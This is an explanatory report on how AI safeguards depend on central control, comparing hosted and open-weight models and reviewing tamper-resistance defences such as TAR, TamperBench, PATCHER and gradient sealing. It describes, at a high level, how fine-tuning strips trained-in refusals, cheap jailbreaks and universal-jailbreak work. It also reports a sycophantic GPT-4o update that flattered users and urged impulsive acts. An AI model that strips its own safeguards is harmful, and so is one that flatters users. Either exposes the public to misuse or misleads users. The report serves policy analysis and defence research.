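# AI safeguards that depend on central control, and their effect on open AI development

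## Open-weight models, hosted models and the powers a provider keeps

An AI safeguard is a measure that makes a model less likely to cause harm, whether through its own errors or deliberate misuse. Companies that run AI models on their own servers use many safeguards, such as checking who their customers are, screening their requests, keeping records, and changing or switching off a model that behaves badly. Each of these needs a *central controller*, a party that must keep acting, or keep a secret, for the safeguard to work. Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, and people can then use the model without going through a central controller. A *centrally controlled safeguard* stops working once a model is published this way, while an *independent safeguard* keeps working.

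People want downloadable models so that they can keep their data to themselves and decide when the model changes, reasons that members of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, gave in *Open AI in the Wild* (2026). Critics fear that anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. This worry grows as the best downloadable models come to trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, a gap estimated by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies urged the US not to impose broad restrictions, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*.

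### Weights, and what a developer can release

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called *weights*. The model passes data through layers of connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. During training, as Bengio and colleagues explain, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The weights end up storing both the model's knowledge and its behavioral tendencies.

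*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data, and it costs far less than the original training. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and someone else can fine-tune the same model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. *Inference* is the use of a model to answer a request, which a computer does by running the request through the weights. This doesn't change the weights, and the computer doesn't need to contact the developer.

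According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train. Its file is 60.8 gibibytes, and it runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The developer pays for training once, and each copy after that costs only as much as the download.

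Bengio and colleagues order models by how much access their developers give to outsiders. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, people can use some models only through an application, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, while others, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, also take requests from customers' own programs. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 on OpenAI's machines. All but the first of these are *hosted models*, which users reach only through servers that someone else runs. An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download, run and change.

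A fully open model comes with its weights, data and code, and with no limits on use. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and Meta's Llama licences also restrict use. People often call any downloadable model "open source", though OpenAI prefers "open-weight" for its gpt-oss models and warns that some of the surrounding tools may remain proprietary.

The difference matters a good deal to science. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers need the training data to find out where a model picked up a bias. The difference matters much less to control, because releasing the weights alone puts a model beyond its developer's reach. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers struggle to enforce such terms and that malicious users can ignore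 them.

### One request, on a server and at home

Suppose a student asks Claude Fable 5, a hosted model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, how a virus assembles its outer shell. The student has to sign in first, which links the request to an account. A *safety classifier* then checks the request. This is a separate, smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned these classifiers cautiously at launch and had them divert most questions about biology and chemistry. The student would probably have received an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice saying so.

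The provider can also check the answer before it reaches the user. NeuralTrust, a security company, says that OpenAI uses classifiers to monitor the internal activity of its GPT-5.6 models as they write, and that if the pattern suggests harmful content, the system holds back the text until another check decides whether to continue.

Finally, a provider can log traffic. Anthropic announced at the launch that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It wanted the records to catch attacks that run across many requests and to find *false positives*, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. By September, Anthropic had begun to offer businesses protections that it calls equivalent to keeping no data, while still policing malicious use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

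If the model's weights are published, the student can run it on their own computer. This is hypothetical for Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic has not published, but real for gpt-oss-120b. A program loads the weights into memory, runs the question through them and prints the answer, all without a network connection. The student doesn't sign in to anything, no classifier examines the question or the answer, and no log exists unless the student keeps one. The model still has whatever habits training has put into its weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests.

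Some publishers supply filters along with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools very valuable to release but trivial for users to disable. OpenAI tells developers who build on gpt-oss that in some settings they will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

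A hosted model's safeguards can lie outside its weights, as two of Anthropic's products illustrate. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one set of weights, but Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies.

### Five powers

The provider of a hosted model has five powers that a publisher of weights gives up. It can see how people use the model, know who those people are, block a request or a customer, update the model or the safeguards around it for everyone at once, and withdraw the model. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar point in 2024, when they listed the inability to monitor use and the inability to rescind access among five properties that distinguish open models.

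In practice, these powers depend on one another. Anthropic can give Mythos 5 to some customers and Fable 5 to the rest only because it can tell its customers apart. It can more easily correct a classifier that blocks too much if it has seen what the classifier blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the company changed these safeguards in August 2026, about 85% fewer biology questions fell back to the weaker model in its tests. Customers received the change without installing anything. The publisher of an open-weight model can also release an improved version, but people who already have the old one may never hear of it or may prefer what they have.

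A provider that holds these powers may not use them successfully. Before the launch of Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress in a brief session towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user deal with a model as if it had no safeguards. Providers also do not always decide for themselves when to use their powers. On 12 June 2026, only days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the US government had ordered it to in an export control directive. A government could not have achieved the same result for a model already on thousands of private machines, because nobody would have been able to suspend access to it.

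### A reversal that open weights would have ruled out

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, is the clearest case of withdrawal. The company began releasing an update on 24 April 2025, and every user had it by the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's pre-launch tests had not detected this behaviour. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but trial users liked the new version, and the company released it.

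According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback on the GPT-4o update for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of each conversation, and the change quickly dealt with much of the problem. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying users, according to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The same article puts the number of active users at 500 million.

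In August of the same year OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b. If the same flaw had turned up in that model, the company could have repeated almost none of this. It does not see conversations on other people's machines, so it would have had to learn of the flaw from outsiders. It cannot add new instructions to their prompts. It could have replaced the file with a better one, but every copy already downloaded would have kept running. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that after release it can neither add mitigations against someone who fine-tunes the model for harm nor revoke that person's access. Casper and colleagues, who compare the two models for this reason, report over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

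Taking the file down would still have helped somewhat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that stopping downloads slows the spread of a harmful model, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Bengio and colleagues add that removing a model from the big sharing sites is a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

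A hosted provider can replace the model its users are running, which let OpenAI fix the fault in the April update in a day but had also let it spread the fault in a day. The update reached hundreds of millions of people, none of whom had chosen it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in this way in under a year. A bad update to an open-weight model is a separate file, so anyone content with the old version can keep using it.

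### Inference hosts

Many people who want to use an open-weight model don't own the hardware to run it. *Open AI in the Wild* cites earlier research showing that the larger models need computing on the scale of a data centre. These users can rent machines from a general cloud service, such as Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, and load the weights themselves, or they can use an *inference host*, a company that runs models, often other developers' open-weight models, on its servers for customers. Kapoor and colleagues name Together and Amazon Bedrock as examples. OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss in ChatGPT or through its own programming interface, so anyone who wants a hosted copy has to get it from an inference host.

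An inference host has central control over its own customers' use of a model, because it holds their accounts, receives their requests and chooses which version of the model answers them.

| Power | Provider of a hosted model | Publisher of open weights | Inference host running those weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | Can log all traffic | Sees nothing by default | Can log its own customers' traffic |
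| Know the user | Can check every account | Cannot tell who holds a copy | Can check its own customers |
| Block | Can refuse any request or customer | Cannot block anyone who has a copy | Can refuse its own customers, who may go elsewhere |
| Update | Can change the model for everyone | Can offer a new version | Can switch its own customers to a new version |
| Withdraw | Can end all access | Can stop its own downloads; copies remain | Can drop the model from its own service |

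The developer of the weights does not see what happens on the host's servers unless the two agree to it. Kapoor and colleagues think the developer sometimes could, because a dedicated host knows which models it is running and might apply some monitoring at the developer's request. Hosts can also get a fix to more users than the developer could alone. If OpenAI issued a corrected gpt-oss, a host could move all its customers to the new version at once, including those who had never heard of the flaw.

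But a customer whom one host turns away can use the same model through another host or download the weights. Someone whom Anthropic turns away from Fable 5 cannot do this, even though other companies also sell access to it, because Anthropic applies its rules to those platforms too, as it did with its 30-day retention rule. How much a host's safeguards can achieve therefore depends on how many of its customers could run the model themselves. That may be most of them for a model the size of gpt-oss-20b, but it is probably very few for the largest open-weight models.

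## How to tell whether a safeguard needs a central controller

A rule that tells developers to monitor for misuse, or to withdraw a model that proves dangerous, assumes that they still can. For a hosted model they usually can, and for a downloaded copy they can't. Many proposed safeguards are harder to place, because they run in a chip, at a company that sells DNA or inside the weights themselves. Five questions, asked in this order, show whether a safeguard needs a central controller and who that would be:

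1. Where does the check run?
2. Who holds the key or secret it relies on?
3. Does it need a live connection?
4. Does it need later updates or withdrawal?
5. Does it survive when the user changes the software or the weights?

### What the answers imply

If the check runs on the server that answers the user's requests, whoever runs that server is the controller, and the safeguard ends when the user takes the model elsewhere. Researchers at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, looked for such safeguards in an existing framework for managing the risks of advanced models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Its three main tools for models of intermediate risk were identity checks, limits on what passes through the programming interface, and oversight of where the model is deployed.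 All three depend on the developer controlling the interface between users and the model.

A check that runs on the user's own machine may still need a controller if it relies on a secret. One example is a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise a model's text. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds a watermark into a model's weights, so every copy marks its own output without contacting anyone. The detector measures how much more likely a text is under the marked weights than under the original ones. Anyone who had both versions of the model's last layer could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark, so the developer has to keep the original layer private and run the detector as a service. If the developer closed the service, the copies would still mark text, but outsiders could no longer check it.

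A safeguard that needs a live connection fails when the user disconnects the machine, but one that works offline can still have a central controller, as proposals for licensing AI chips show. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as cryptographic keys that each unlock a set amount of computation. After that, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new key from the licence provider. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the operator could request the key digitally or through human intermediaries. A chip that never connected to the internet would therefore still depend on the licence provider.

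Some safeguards also need regular updates. A safety classifier, for instance, has to change as people find ways around it. Users of an open-weight model may never install an update, so a safeguard that goes out of date quickly needs a controller in practice, even if its first version would run without one. An argument that a model is safe to release also fails for open weights if it depends on being able to withdraw the model later.

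The last question is what users can do to a safeguard they have access to. They can delete a filter, replace the program that runs the model or retrain the weights. They can also combine the model with others and pass on the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that they can do all this without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. The answer is often a matter of degree, described by *tamper resistance*, the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model whose weights one holds. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make this laborious.

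### Who has to stay in control

The table applies the questions to ten safeguards. The classifier, log and identity check are hosted, and the watermark is built into the weights.

| Safeguard | Where the check runs | Key or secret | Live connection | Updates or withdrawal | Survives changes by the user | Who must stay in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | None | No | Helpful, but users may decline them | No, fine-tuning can remove it | Nobody, while users leave it alone |
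| Safety classifier | Provider's server | Provider runs the classifier | Yes | Yes, as attacks change | No, a downloaded copy runs without it | Developer or inference host |
| Usage log | Provider's server | Provider holds the records | Yes | Someone must keep reviewing it | No, a downloaded copy runs without it | Developer or inference host |
| Identity check | Provider's sign-in | Provider holds the accounts | Yes | Yes, to close accounts | No, a downloaded copy runs without it | Developer or inference host |
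| Download gate | Sharing site | Site and developer control access to the file | Only for the download | Closing it leaves copies in use | No, a recipient can pass the file on | Developer and sharing site, until a copy leaks |
| Output watermark | Mark in the weights, detector at the developer | Developer holds the original layer | Only for detection | Detector must stay in service | Partly | Developer |
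| Chip licence | In the chip | Issuer holds the signing key | No, but licences run out | Yes, by renewal | Yes, short of an attack on the chip | Chip maker and state |
| Data filtering | Before training | None | No | No | Largely, though users can supply the missing material | Nobody |
| DNA-order screening | DNA seller | None that concerns the model | None to the model | Sellers must keep it current | Yes | Nobody with power over the model |
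| Software patching | The software under attack | None that concerns the model | None to the model | Vendors and users must keep patching | Yes | Nobody with power over the model |

Chip licences give control to parties that may have had nothing to do with the model. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a scheme in which a chip stays disabled unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The manufacturer would have to supply firmware, the software built into the chip, that accepts only genuine updates and can't be rolled back to an older version. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary security features. Changing the model's weights would not get around the licence. Attacking the chip might, but it could require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A scheme that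 covered only specialised AI chips would not restrict a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

The safeguards in the last two rows depend on people's continued work, since DNA sellers have to screen their orders and software companies have to fix their bugs. Tse and colleagues count mandatory sequence checks by DNA providers among the defences that make a society more resilient, and making them mandatory takes a state. But neither the state nor the seller needs any power over the model or its users. The same check applies to a customer who used a hosted model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. Both measures are therefore independent safeguards, because the term concerns control over copies of the model.

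Another way to sort safeguards is by the layer at which they operate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) divides them into hardware, software, institutions and legal liability, and matches each layer to the threats it can reduce. This helps find gaps, and the paper concludes that no single layer deals with every threat. It is less useful for telling whether a safeguard needs a central controller, because one layer can include some that do and some that don't. The software layer, for instance, includes both safety tests that a developer finishes before release and the metering of requests, which only works while somebody is serving the model.

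### Defences before, during and after fine-tuning

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, sort defences by when they act:

- *Alignment-stage defences* strengthen a model before its developer makes it available, for instance by training it against simulated attacks.
- *Fine-tuning-stage defences* change how later training works, for instance by mixing in examples of safe behaviour.
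- *Post-tuning defences* repair a model after someone has fine-tuned it, by retraining it to behave safely or by editing particular weights.

Hossain and colleagues write that fine-tuning-stage and post-tuning defences "presuppose centralized control over fine-tuning". When a customer fine-tunes GPT-5 on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI runs the training, so it can add safety examples to the customer's data and test and repair the resulting model before the customer uses it. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss at home runs the training alone, so OpenAI cannot add these steps. Alignment-stage defences are already in the weights when the user receives them, so they can be used in both hosted and open-weight models.

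Users of open-weight models could still choose to apply the later defences. Hossain and colleagues treat accidental damage, in which harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, as a threat alongside deliberate tampering. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes has good reason to prevent such damage. A central controller adds the power to impose a defence on somebody who doesn't want it.

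The stage at which a defence is applied shows who has to act, but not how well the defence works. All 21 models in the TamperBench tests, including five with extra alignment-stage defences, were vulnerable to at least one attack. Control over fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

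### Safeguards that a user can trivially disable

Casper and colleagues consider a safeguard specifically relevant to open-weight models only if it can be applied to an open-weight release and users cannot trivially disable it. They give filters for harmful outputs as an example of one that fails this test.

They find five kinds of technique that qualify: curating the training data, training for tamper resistance, testing how a model behaves after tampering, releasing a model in stages, and tracing where a model came from. Only the first two hinder a user after release. Testing and staged release help a developer decide whether to publish the weights, and tracing helps others study what happened afterwards. So a measure can meet the criterion without preventing any misuse.

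The word "trivially" matters because it excludes a filter that a user can remove by deleting a line of code, but allows tamper-resistant training, which takes some knowledge to undo. In practice, the difference can be small. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that even where a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attack also needs to succeed only once, because, as Tse and colleagues describe, a skilled team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without that skill to download and run. A rule about deliberate misuse therefore needs to consider how much effort it would take the most capable person willing to share an altered copy to remove the safeguard.

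### Borderline cases

Suppose a school runs an open-weight model as a homework helper and keeps the filter that came with it. The filter works without the developer's help, and the school doesn't want to remove it. The pupils can't remove it because they reach the model through the school's server, which makes the school the central controller. A pupil who downloads the same model at home can run it without the filter. The UK AI Security Institute thinks such add-ons can protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and can give developers something to build into their products. A regulator can reasonably give a developer credit for those benefits, but should give none for stopping a determined user.

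Download gates control only the first transfer of a model from its developer to a user. Hugging Face lets developers require people to request access to a model, and Meta has used this for its Llama models. Applicants fill in their details, accept a licence, and then wait up to a few days for a review. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists one advantage, that developers need to vet each user only once, but adds that such agreements often do little to prevent unauthorised use or distribution.

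The licence terms also tend to disappear from view as people modify and republish a model. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2026) examined 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face and traced the models derived from 1,916 that had ethical restrictions on their use. The share of derived models that still publicly showed such restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps, where a step might be one round of fine-tuning or a merger with another model. The study did not measure whether people obeyed the restrictions.

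Watermarks differ in how easily users can avoid or remove them. If the program that runs the model adds the watermark, the user can choose another program. A watermark in the weights is harder to avoid, though some are easy to find. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that one method puts the watermark in the output-layer bias, a component many open models don't have, so its presence reveals the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues report that their watermark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones for open models. They also cite a 2025 study in which no existing method remained detectable after common modifications such as fine-tuning or compression.

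Some schemes give users part of a model, or a whole model that they can't run freely. A developer can keep some layers on its own server, lock the model to approved hardware, or encrypt the weights so that users need the developer to prepare each input. Casper and colleagues don't count these as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. The questions about keys and connections give the same answer. The encryption scheme is also far from practical, because existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in gpt-oss-120b.

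Hosted fine-tuning gives users more freedom but still has a central controller. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's Tinker service, which lets customers train a model with their own data and methods while the company can still monitor them and revoke their access. The company also publishes open-weight models, and it proposes services like Tinker as a step before a full release.

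The answers to the five questions can therefore change during a single launch. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, according to Tse and colleagues. It then widened access through its API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Identity checks and logs could cover every user until the weights were published, but after that they could not cover people who ran their own copies.

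## Refusals trained into the weights

Training puts refusals into a model's weights, so they work without a central controller, but users can remove them. Researchers have been trying to make removal harder, and whether a law could sensibly require permanent refusals depends on how far they have succeeded.

### What refusal training changes

Developers usually teach a model to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the model learns from the ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). If the raters rate a polite refusal above instructions for making a bomb, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

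Both methods change how likely the model is to give each answer, but neither has a step that deletes what the model learned earlier about chemistry or viruses. For example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has had refusal training, correctly answered 70.5% of a set of expert-level biology questions. Guessing would have scored 25%. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon maker would need but don't ask for hazardous information.

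The change can also be shallow. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one based on those before it. Research cited in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. Once an answer opens with an apology, the rest of the refusal tends to follow, so training can produce refusals without changing much beyond the opening.

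Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, give a mathematical reason why fine-tuning can bring back an ability that a model was trained to hide. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps along a gradient, the direction that most quickly improves the model's score on the new data. They prove that the forbidden ability gained in one small step is limited mainly by how much of the gradient points towards that ability. Teaching a model to give safe answers lowers its current score on forbidden tasks but doesn't necessarily shrink this part of the gradient. Two models can therefore give identical answers at release and differ greatly in how quickly they would pick up the forbidden ability. The proof concerns suppressed knowledge, but the same reasoning seems to apply to refusals.

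### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to solve this problem by including the attacker's fine-tuning in the developer's own training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, looks for starting weights from which an attack goes badly:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples for 64 steps.
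3. At several points along the attack, the developer measures how well the safeguard is holding. For refusals, this means checking whether the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.
4. The developer calculates which change to the attacked weights would make the safeguard hold better, and applies that change to the weights from before the attack.
5. In the same update, the developer corrects those weights on ordinary text, so that the model keeps its general ability.
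6. The developer repeats steps 2 to 5, 100 times for refusals and 750 times when the aim is to block dangerous knowledge.

Step 4 takes a shortcut by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. This lets TAR calculate a correction at the end of the attack and apply it to the starting weights. An exact calculation would have to trace how every starting weight affects the whole attack, which is impractical with billions of weights.

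The objective has two parts, one for resistance and one for ability:

$$\min_{\theta}\; a\cdot\operatorname{mean}_{A}\big[R(A(\theta))\big]+b\cdot K(\theta)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights that the developer will release. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the sum as small as possible.
- $A$ is a simulated attack, $A(\theta)$ is the weights after it, and the mean is taken over the attacks that the developer simulates.
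- $R$, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the safeguard fails in the attacked model. The developer measures it on examples of what the safeguard is meant to block.
- $K$, the retain loss, is high when the model loses general ability. The developer measures it on ordinary text.
- $a$ and $b$ are numbers that set how much each part counts.

The retain loss is itself a sum:

$$K(\theta)=\operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[P(\theta,x)+\lVert h(\theta,x)-h(\theta_0,x)\rVert^2\big]$$

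The first term, $P$, is the model's error in predicting a piece of ordinary text $x$. In the second term, $h$ is the model's internal activity as it reads $x$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights after step 1. This term grows as the model's activity drifts from what it was before the resistance training began.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a good deal. To block knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. The model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, but the attack then recovered. The researchers next rewarded the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the next token throughout the attack, and eventually the simulated attacks failed from start to finish.

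### What TAR achieved in its first tests

TAR protected refusals only slightly. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

TAR did much better at blocking knowledge. Across 26 attacks, the defended model averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended one. But its score on general knowledge fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. The developer can trade some of this resistance for general knowledge. With $a$ at 1 instead of 4, the general knowledge score was 62.5%, but the score on the biology questions after attack rose to 39.9%.

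The defence was weaker against some kinds of attack that Tamirisa and colleagues hadn't simulated. When they added one missing kind to the simulations, the average biology score after attack fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. So a developer can patch a known gap before release, but an attacker can choose a method afterwards. Results also varied from run to run when attacks were twice the usual length. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around the defence.

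### Results from TamperBench

The inventors of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on, so Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put every defence through the same tests. They note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers have found that the best defences resist only several hundred.

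One study tested 21 models with up to about 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds used only harmless training text, six used harmful material, and one disturbed the model's internal activity without changing its weights. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

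An attack counted in the search only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. Without this limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the exam, down from 59%. A model this impaired may agree to every request but be of little use to a criminal.

Worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for every model. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it lay between 0.86 and 0.90. Some smaller models refused about as rarely but scored lower, mostly because their harmful answers were of lower quality. Larger models did not score lower in preliminary tests, where one with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

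TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also greatly reduced the model's general performance. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the same model without the defence. Part of the gap arose because 22% of the TAR model's answers didn't give the letter that the exam required. Grading that overlooked this raised its score to 0.24, still only a little more than half the undefended model's score.

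This loss of ability makes the safety result harder to interpret, since a weaker model also writes worse harmful answers. But it can't fully explain the result, because after malicious tampering the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. A second automatic grader's scores were also more favourable to TAR, with an average harmfulness of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 without the defence. TAR does make refusals more durable, but few developers would accept the loss of ability in a product.

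Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences afresh to three models. None withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences left the Llama models with exam scores below 0.10, and average harmfulness under malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

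The defences worked better against a weakened attack, which used much less training and data in which only 2% of examples were harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against this attack. The first, Booster, trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning gains the attacker little. It cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The second, a variant of TAR, cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 whichever defence they used. These defences might therefore help a company whose training data contains a few bad examples by mistake, but they would do little against someone who wants to remove the refusals.

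TamperBench's experiments cover only refusals, so they don't show how well a model would resist tampering if its developer had filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

### Newer defences

TAR simulates a new attack for every update, so simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack of 300 steps, records the total change in the weights, and reuses it for the next 1,000 updates. If $\theta$ is the current weights and $\delta$ is the recorded change, PATCHER trains the model to answer safely at both $\theta$ and $\theta+\delta$. This takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times if the attack and the defence run in parallel.

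In the main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER worked well when the attacker's data came from the same collection as the simulated attacks. The model then gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. When the attacker's data came from a different collection, PATCHER's figure rose to 71.4%, against 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The defended model could still learn mathematics from harmless fine-tuning about as well as before. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in this comparison, with 91.2% harmful answers when the data came from the same collection, which shows that a defence's measured performance can depend heavily on who tests it and how.

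Li and colleagues propose gradient sealing, which aims to stop a model from acquiring forbidden knowledge through later fine-tuning rather than to preserve its refusals. The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and notes which internal units receive rising inputs during training. The developer then discards the copy and trains the original so that the same units receive strongly negative inputs when the model processes such material. In that range, a unit's output hardly changes when its input does, so very little of the gradient passes through it and further training has a weaker signal for updating the weights.

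The results vary by model. On biology questions like those used to test TAR, a sealed model with 7 billion weights scored 34.1% after an attack, compared with 65.4% for the undefended version. An older method did almost as well, at 34.8%. In another test, the developer wanted to keep facts about a group of authors out of the models, and attackers tried to teach the models those facts. Sealing lowered the attackers' best score with a still-useful model from 50.1% to 27.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but only from 98.5% to 98.4% on a Qwen model with 9 billion.

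Sealing seems to reduce a model's ability less than TAR does. The sealed models in the main comparison kept at least 95% of their normal performance, and three that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on economics did about as well on it as undefended models. Hossain and colleagues did not test sealing or PATCHER, so neither has undergone the same worst-case search as TAR.

### Fine-tuning for medicine, security and small languages

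A law that let developers publish weights only if nobody could remove the model's refusals would in practice ban open-weight releases, because no model that Hossain and colleagues tested would qualify. A more modest law might require a minimum score on a test like TamperBench. The case for this is reasonable, since even partial resistance deters casual wrongdoers and the law would give developers a reason to improve it. But a skilled attacker could still remove the refusals and publish the altered copy for everyone else, and much of the burden would fall on people who fine-tune models for legitimate work.

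Many of these people weaken refusals without meaning to. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on harmless medical exam questions, between 33% and 38% of the harmful requests in three safety tests succeeded. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Safety was worse in three families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, but better in UltraMedical. The declines probably occurred because training on clinical questions rewards a model for answering, which weakens its tendency to refuse. The UltraMedical result suggests that a careful developer can avoid the damage.

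A strict law could count a hospital's ordinary fine-tuning as the removal of a safeguard. If the original developer were responsible for what happened to every copy, it would have reason to forbid fine-tuning or stop publishing weights.

Models that resist fine-tuning also cause trouble for specialists whose subject is close to the blocked one. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned TAR models on economics. The model whose biology knowledge was blocked improved its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and the block held. But they warn that a model may perform poorly if a harmless user's fine-tuning data contains material from the blocked subject. The defence responds to the content of the data and can't take account of the user's purpose, so it might hinder a hospital laboratory that studies viruses or a security team that trains a model on past software attacks to recognise new ones.

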